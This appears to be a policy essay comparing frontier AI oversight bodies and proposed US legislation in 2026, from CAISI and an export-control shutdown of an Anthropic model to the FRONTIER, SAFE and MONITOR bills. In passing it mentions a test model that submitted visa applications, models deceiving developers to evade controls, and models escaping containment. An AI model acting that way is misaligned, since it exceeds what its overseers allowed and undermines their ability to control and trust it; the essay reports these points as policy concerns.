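Regulators sometimes misjudge what the public will accept. The 1972 court decision left in place a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Carmakers put it in 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned any requirement for it and limited seat-belt warning buzzers to eight seconds.

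Companies also need rules that stay stable long enough to plan around. A developer may spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and it would reasonably object if the tests changed before the run finished. Khan adds that open consultation makes an agency that keeps updating its standards less likely to be captured by the companies it regulates, since a developer will be the best-equipped party in any private discussion.

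Slow procedure protects strict rules as well as weak ones. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled the requirement that cars have automatic crash protection, such as airbags. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that NHTSA had not properly justified the cancellation, and the agency issued a new requirement the following year. The same kind of court review had delayed airbags in 1972.

If an agency can write an AI rule in a month, it can repeal one just as fast, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss whoever makes that decision. Congress could allow quick rules only when they add protection, and require full notice and comment before the agency repeals a permanent rule. Developers would object, fairly, that this makes an overcautious regulator hard to correct. An expiry date on every quick rule would meet much of that objection, because a mistaken rule would lapse unless the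 agency justified it through full notice and comment.

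## AI oversight bodies that already exist

Several governments already run bodies that oversee frontier AI, and these bodies have faced the same choices about money, leaders and powers as older agencies. Their record is short, since the oldest are about three years old, but it already includes directors leaving and missed deadlines. In June 2026, one US department forced a leading model off the market within hours.

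### CAISI, a testing office without a statute

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and is not a regulator. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) says the center will be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying in May 2025, about AI, "we're not going to regulate it."

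No act of Congress created CAISI, and no law requires developers to deal with it, so its testing depends on their consent. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST their major new models before and after release, but those agreements did not cover other developers or provide for public results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

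Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. At the top General Schedule salary, that would pay about 50 people and leave nothing for computing. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year. The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

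CAISI also had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then gave the job to Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the paperwork (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months, and the department gave no details of why (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*), and the center still had no permanent director in November.

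The center's best-known public work compared Chinese models with American ones. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its test findings where possible, after reports that it had been ordered to stop (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI had not resumed publishing by November. By then officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry.

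CAISI has kept working on evaluation methods. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISI. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The result is useful, but Meta, itself a frontier developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. With $10 million a year, the center has to accept help from companies with such ties.

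The center's newest name, used in FedScoop's title, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It took that name in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The administration changed the center's name, director, publishing policy and reporting line without needing a vote in Congress.

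### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave the leading role in model testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), several agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

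Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order expressly does not authorise licensing. It doesn't name CAISI, and NIST's director takes part only as a channel for consulting the Commerce Secretary. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

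The order gave the agencies 60 days, and they reportedly finished in early August, around the deadline. That is far quicker than any rulemaking described above, but the administration was still keeping the result secret in mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*). The order also came with no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the software-flaw clearinghouse the order required it to set up.

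The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes using government-funded research centers, which don't rely on developers' money, as assessors. This seems a cheap improvement, because the centers it names already have secure facilities and defence contracts. Using them would not help with risks other than hacking, such as biological weapons, because the order's tests don't cover those risks.

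The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Under the order, the agency can request access but not require it.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to immediately cut off access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

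The department cited national security but did not disclose its specific reason. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five Democratic senators wrote that the department later described the problem as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic and the department negotiated in private. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

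The government had legal authority for this, though Congress had not written the law with chatbots in mind. Export-control law restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, and sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most of these decisions from court review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic therefore had little chance of a quick court ruling, and the senators asked what process a company could use to rebut the government's evidence.

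They also worried that customers may choose Chinese models if American ones can become unavailable overnight. According to their letter, one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order. A share price is weak evidence of what customers did, but a hospital or bank that had built Fable 5 into its systems would have good reason to want a second supplier.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement licensing without a statute. The description fits OpenAI's case well, since the company had a finished product and waited 12 days for permission that no law required. The center, a liberal think tank, accepts that the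 executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to attach conditions, such as disclosure and access to the courts.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy.

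The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, jailbreaks and similar incidents.

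The force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate late notification, but discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The force has no statute or penalties of its own. Developers might still take the warning seriously after what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5.

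On 3 December the White House published the companies' deadlines. By 31 December each must form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies got four weeks' public notice to hire an auditor, and few firms are qualified. Each company will also choose its own auditor, which risks the conflict of interest that Nguyen and colleagues warned of.

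### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act. The office is part of the Commission's digital policy department and draws on the Commission's budget. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some worked on the safety of general-purpose models. Others promoted European AI research and helped companies adopt the technology, so the office combines promotion with regulation, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did.

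The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of any body described here. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $150 million. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

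The law places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models, and it presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission may change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object, whereas Romney's bill would have left that decision to Congress. The law also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the office to a dangerous model, which gives the office a source of warnings other than the developers.

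The office's first large task was a code of practice that shows developers how to meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it, and about a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups took part. The law required it by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta still has to obey the law but must show compliance in another way.

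The Commission could not fine the developers during the first year of those duties. The delay gave the new AI Office time to hire, and it resembles the phased start that would have spared the Building Safety Regulator its backlog. The AI Office is less insulated from political pressure than an EU data protection authority. Its staff prepare the cases, but the commissioners, who also negotiate trade with the United States, make the major decisions.

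### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain took the opposite approach, giving its AI Security Institute money and skilled staff but no legal powers. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched it in November 2023, building on a taskforce from earlier that year. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a minister could close it without an act of Parliament. The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the institute's annual budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million.

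The institute has employed more than 100 technical staff. It has advertised senior research posts at up to about £145,000, roughly half of it an allowance for technical skill on top of ordinary civil service pay. Frontier developers pay far more, but the institute's hiring shows that a department can recruit researchers without a special statute if the finance ministry agrees to the salaries.

The institute's access to models has been less reliable than its budget. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies had not given it access before release, although they had promised at a summit the previous November to cooperate. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Companies benefit from the expert testing, some of it by people who can see classified information. But they can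 stop cooperating at any time, and the institute cannot delay a release whatever it finds.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 gave oversight of frontier AI developers to existing state offices. Since 1 January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't charge the industry a fee, so the state budget pays for this oversight.

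In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined the law's first year. They describe a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check the companies' claims. The state still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports to look at first. The group wants California to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

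I think their list points to the weak half of the bargain.

The law doesn't require an outside audit, so officials who doubt a company's framework must rely mostly on incident reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's investigators. The pool of experts is also small. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

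New York's RAISE Act instead creates a dedicated office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already charges those firms for the cost of supervising them, and the new office will likewise divide its costs among the large frontier developers. This protects it from a tight state budget but makes it depend on a handful of companies for its funding. The office can write rules, and the law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

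### Speed and legal footing

The timing of events in 2026 only partly supports the view that governments act fastest when they have the least legal authority.

| Arrangement | Legal footing | Time from signing or launch | What it can require of a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | Existing export-control law | Hours, to shutdown | Cutting off users |
| Executive Order 14409 | Presidential order | About 2 months, to a secret framework | Nothing |
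| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | 93 days, to the first deadline | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | 94 days, to taking effect | Safety frameworks and incident reports |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute | About 6 months, to first published tests | Nothing |
| CAISI | No statute | About 9 months, to first agreements with developers | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | About 12 months, to taking effect | Safety plans, incident reports and fees |
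| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | EU law | 24 months, to enforcement powers | Information, changes to a model or its withdrawal |

The fastest action was taken under a statute, although one poorly suited to it. The accord and SB 53 were almost equally quick after signature, but only SB 53 is binding. But the table leaves out the time spent passing statutes, and the voluntary arrangements were quicker when counted from the first proposal. California's legislature spent most of 2025 on SB 53, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and the EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act.

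The Commerce Department could act in hours because Congress had already given it a broad power it could use without anyone else's agreement. A president who wants an AI regulator to act quickly needs that kind of power in advance, on a firm legal basis. CAISI and the British institute cannot stop a release, however quickly they find a problem.

Negotiating informally was much faster for the company too. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days, whereas under Romney's bill a company could have waited about nine months for a final answer. But the poor legal fit caused trouble afterwards. The department never published a standard that the next developer could follow, so when OpenAI had a new model ready two weeks after the order, it had to ask the government what it would allow.

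## Designs before Congress in late 2026

Six designs for overseeing frontier AI were circulating in Washington in late 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft in June and in July turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan revised in the autumn. In early December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of their SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, and Anthropic has written its own draft. All except the Sanders-Casar bill would assign oversight to the Commerce Department.

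| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Sanders-Casar | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI director, chosen by the Commerce Secretary | Under Secretary, chosen by the Commerce Secretary | New regulator in Commerce | CAISI, in Commerce | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Commerce |
| Money | $100 million a year for three years | July: only a fee to cover a register | — | — | — | — |
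| Hiring powers | Higher pay for technical experts | July: none | — | — | — | — |
| Who tests | CAISI and licensed assessors | Licensed assessors | Independent assessors | Government evaluators inside companies | — | Assessors who certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | — | Secretary's emergency order | Approval needed before release | Secretary can block or halt | Ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Only a court |
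| Start | — | July: main rules due in 180 days | — | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | — | — |
| How thresholds or standards change | — | July: thresholds can only rise | — | Government sets standards | — | Only Congress can set standards |
| State laws | Blocks laws on model development for three years | July: blocks laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Revision: allows stronger laws | Allows stronger laws | Allows stronger laws | — | Blocks frontier AI laws |

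A dash marks a point that the cited accounts of a design do not cover.

### From the June draft to the July bill

The 269-page June draft, the Great American AI Act, put CAISI in charge of testing models and supervising private assessors. It authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, about ten times the center's current appropriation, and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the General Schedule allows. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that sharing enforcement with state attorneys general would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure".

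This was the best-equipped of the designs in money and staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in three months with staff it inherited, which suggests that this agency would also have opened quickly. That prediction is fairly safe, but predictions about its later years are much weaker, because the Secretary could have dismissed the director at will and a later Congress could have declined to appropriate the money.

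The draft failed over a clause preempting state laws. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the clause. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of the clause.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks after the June draft, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* rightly calls fast for Congress. They kept the oversight of frontier models, narrowed the preemption and dropped most of the rest. In some ways the new bill was stricter. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill's basic duties apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26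 operations, whatever their revenue. It also requires developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, which the June draft did not.

But the money, the hiring powers and CAISI all disappeared. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates the new regulator in item 21 of its definitions, which describes an "Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No other provision sets up or funds the office. Large developers would pay a registration fee, but only enough to cover the cost of the register.

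The missing hiring powers matter more than the missing authorisation. Congress could still fund the office through Commerce's yearly budget, but without a statutory exemption the Under Secretary would have to recruit engineers under the ordinary federal pay ceiling. Appointment by the Secretary alone avoids a long wait for Senate confirmation, though it also removes the Senate's check on who gets the job.

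This official would have 180 days to issue three sets of rules: minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, licensing rules for assessors, and criteria for deciding when a changed model needs a new risk assessment. Each must go through notice and comment. Significant rules also normally go through White House review twice, usually for up to 90 days each time. Even a single 90-day review and a 60-day comment period would leave only 30 days to hire staff, write the drafts and answer the comments.

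The rules would therefore almost certainly be late. This is the most confident prediction the record allows about any of the designs, since agencies with far more staff missed most of their Dodd-Frank deadlines. Developers would have to publish safety plans within a year of enactment with or without the rules, but the private assessments could not begin until the Under Secretary licensed an assessor.

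King answers that the office can be small because private specialists would do the technical work, and that Congress should fund CAISI separately to develop testing methods. That is reasonable for later years, but the office would have to write the rules for the specialists before any of them could start.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's autumn revision no longer blocks stronger state laws and that Obernolte has not joined it. They mention no restored funding or hiring powers in their comparison of the bills. If the revision leaves these out, the office would still be as poorly equipped as in July, but states could act while it was starting up.

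### Assessors whom the developers choose

FRONTIER's main safeguard is the independent verification organisation. Under the July text, each very large developer must retain a licensed organisation of its choice. The organisation reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out any recommended fixes, and the organisation has seven days to give an opinion on whether the developer's plan is enough.

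The assessor has to judge whether the developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill provides no method for doing so. Two honest assessors could disagree about a model that might speed up the search for new antibiotics but also slightly raise the chance that someone builds a pathogen. The bill also doesn't expressly penalise a developer that refuses to make a recommended fix, although the Under Secretary's rules might. A refusal would lead to a federal restriction only if the Secretary found the catastrophic risk imminent.

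A developer that chooses and pays its assessor can also replace it with a more lenient one. Countrywide moved to a more lenient bank supervisor in 2007, and bond issuers paid for the ratings that misled investors before the 2008 crisis. This problem closely fits AI, because a few very large developers would be the only customers required to buy assessments. The record therefore supports a fairly confident prediction that assessors would become more lenient over time, but how much that would reduce safety is much less certain.

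The bill contains several defences. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor would lose its licence if models it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and GAO would report every year on whether the assessors were independent.

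Supporters rely most on competition among assessors. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, called for a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the July text shields a licensed assessor from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless the victims prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Investors who lose money because of a careless financial auditor have an easier case to make. King argues that developers will avoid assessors known for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but a lenient assessor could easily be quick and cheap.

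Congress could keep the private specialists and have the Under Secretary assign them to developers. The Senate voted for a similar scheme for credit ratings in 2010, but the final Dodd-Frank Act ordered a study of it instead.

### FRONTIER's emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could restrict a model in two stages. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to allow it. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide.

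A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. If a developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the decision comes on day 40. The Secretary then has five days to issue a final order, with written findings, or the model goes back into use. A final order lasts 90 days, so the two stages can keep a model off the market for up to 135 days. After that, the Secretary needs a new finding to renew the order.

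Except on constitutional grounds, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. A shutdown as short as Fable 5's could therefore begin and end under this bill without a judge seeing the evidence. Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June. It would have received the reasons for the order. At a hearing, it would also have received the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have had to justify it. Congressional committees would have received a copy of the order within three days. The public would see only final orders.

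Even the president could restrict a model on these grounds only through such an order, so a Secretary should not be able to avoid the hearing by using export controls. A determined administration could still claim to be acting for another reason.

The Secretary alone decides whether to issue an order, and only has to consult the Under Secretary. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published relevant testing methods, so a Secretary who has published none can issue a final order without an assessment. Nobody can force the Secretary to act, because the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order.

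The use of past emergency powers depended heavily on who held them. OSHA almost entirely stopped issuing emergency standards after losing in court, while the mine safety agency kept using a nearly identical power. The record therefore supports only the modest prediction that use of the power would vary greatly from one Secretary to the next. The sponsors could reply that a power to halt a company's main product should be narrow, and that the deadlines protect companies from that variation.

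Thresholds are a simpler problem. King, who supports the bill, wants to let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold as well as raise it, and to add a second trigger based on dangerous abilities. He also points out that a company counts as very large only if it passes both the revenue and the spending tests, so a research company that had spent $10 billion and sold nothing would escape the private assessments.

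Congress could easily fix both problems by letting the threshold move up or down and replacing "and" with "or" in the definition.

### Schiff's licensing bill

Like FRONTIER, the MONITOR Act would have private assessors test advanced models, but developers would need the regulator's approval before releasing them.

Licensing agencies usually fall behind at first. England's Building Safety Regulator and the EPA's chemical reviewers both ran far past their legal time limits. Because this happened in such different industries, we can be fairly confident that MONITOR would also start slowly. The record provides less evidence about whether delays would make AI safer. The FDA's year-long delay over thalidomide prevented many birth defects, but reviewers rarely know in advance which delay will matter.

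Supporters can reasonably reply that a frontier regulator would review perhaps a few dozen models a year, compared with the hundreds of buildings that overwhelmed the English regulator. They can also point out that developers already wait for permission, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as formalising the administration's present approach, so the bill would replace an informal wait with a legal one. Whether that is an improvement for companies depends on how the bill treats late decisions and whether the regulator can hire people to read the assessors' work.

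### Does an 18-month wait undo the SAFE AI Act?

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. The bill would also impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

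CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities, or how much the company puts into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three main bills, partly because this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Their main objection is that most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a given AI ability could fall about 47-fold in that time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might be fully able to improve itself in 2027. If that happens, the limits on automated research would take effect after the development they were meant to control.

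The bill's timing is also a problem. If Congress passed it in June 2027, most of it would take effect in December 2028, a few weeks before a new president took office. That president could replace the officials who had spent 18 months preparing the standards before those officials had applied the standards to more than a few models.

Still, 18 months is a realistic estimate of how long the work takes. The CFPB took a year just to open, and the EU waited two years before it could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. The July version of FRONTIER would not have been much faster. Its private assessments become compulsory one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor with capacity to take a client. Even if that license were issued the day the licensing rules came out, 180 days after enactment, assessments would not become compulsory until day 545, or about 18 months.

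The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, which would make up for part of the delay. But the Secretary would need evidence to use it, and the evaluators who would supply most of that evidence might not yet be working inside the companies. Until they were, the Secretary would depend on CAISI's voluntary tests, developers' reports and whatever the states had learned.

The wait weakens SAFE considerably but doesn't undo it. Congress could fix much of the problem by giving CAISI's existing testers a legal right of access on the day the president signs the bill, while keeping the 18 months for the safety standards, which need public comment. That would follow the example of the CFPB, which started with the work its staff could already do.

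Hiring may be a bigger obstacle than the start date. Placing ten evaluators at each of six companies would take 60 people, more than CAISI's entire current appropriation could pay at the top General Schedule salary. The record of past agencies gives high confidence that there will be a shortage unless Congress also raises pay. Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers every day may also adopt the company's views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rotates the resident inspectors it posts at power plants for this reason.

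Jacobs and the other sponsors argue that no industry should police itself, and SAFE avoids FRONTIER's problem of assessors who need the developers' business. Beyer says the sponsors are still asking experts and safety leaders for input on the text, so the start date could change before they introduce the bill. Maloy's support also gives SAFE a Republican sponsor, which neither of the other two main bills now has.

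### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

In September, Irwin reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) that Sanders and Casar had announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most tasks. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected in a November headline that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

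Congress last created a cabinet department, the Department of Homeland Security, in 2002. It opened within months because it took over 22 existing agencies and their staff. An AI department would have little to inherit beyond CAISI's small team, so it would probably take longer. Congress also finds small bodies easier to create than large ones, which makes the bill less likely to pass. Lists of forbidden traits in a statute would go out of date, as computing thresholds do. The record is otherwise of little help, because the United States has never set up a department to stop a technology that hundreds of millions of people already use.

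The sponsors have the best answer to the objection that a new department would be slow, because during a pause its delays would hold up the companies instead of leaving the public unprotected. The companies would want Congress to staff the department quickly, just as waste companies wanted the EPA to finish its landfill standards before the 1990 ban. But the same pressure could lead them to lobby Congress to end the pause.

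### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's discussion draft on 16 October. Hashim (2026) describes it critically in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Like FRONTIER, the draft requires private assessors, but they would need no licence and could certify themselves. Hashim quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Experience with bond ratings and bank charters supports his prediction. It is firmer than the similar prediction about FRONTIER because assessors under Anthropic's draft would have no licence to lose.

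The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the assessors. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Critics say the court would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model available. These provisions fit Terry Moe's account of how regulated firms bargain over an agency's procedures.

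Commerce would probably win few such orders in time. A court found OSHA's forecast of asbestos deaths too uncertain to justify an emergency limit, and evidence about what an AI model might do would be at least as uncertain. But OSHA was regulating whole industries, and a judge might find it easier to rule on one model with clear test results. Courts can also issue temporary orders within days.

Supporters could point to the Fable 5 shutdown, which Anthropic had little chance of challenging quickly in court. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has since said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

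The draft is risky because it combines preemption with fixed rules. The Commerce Department could not set standards for assessors or define a safe model, and states could not fill the gap. Only Congress could make the rules stricter, and it did so for drug safety only after disasters.
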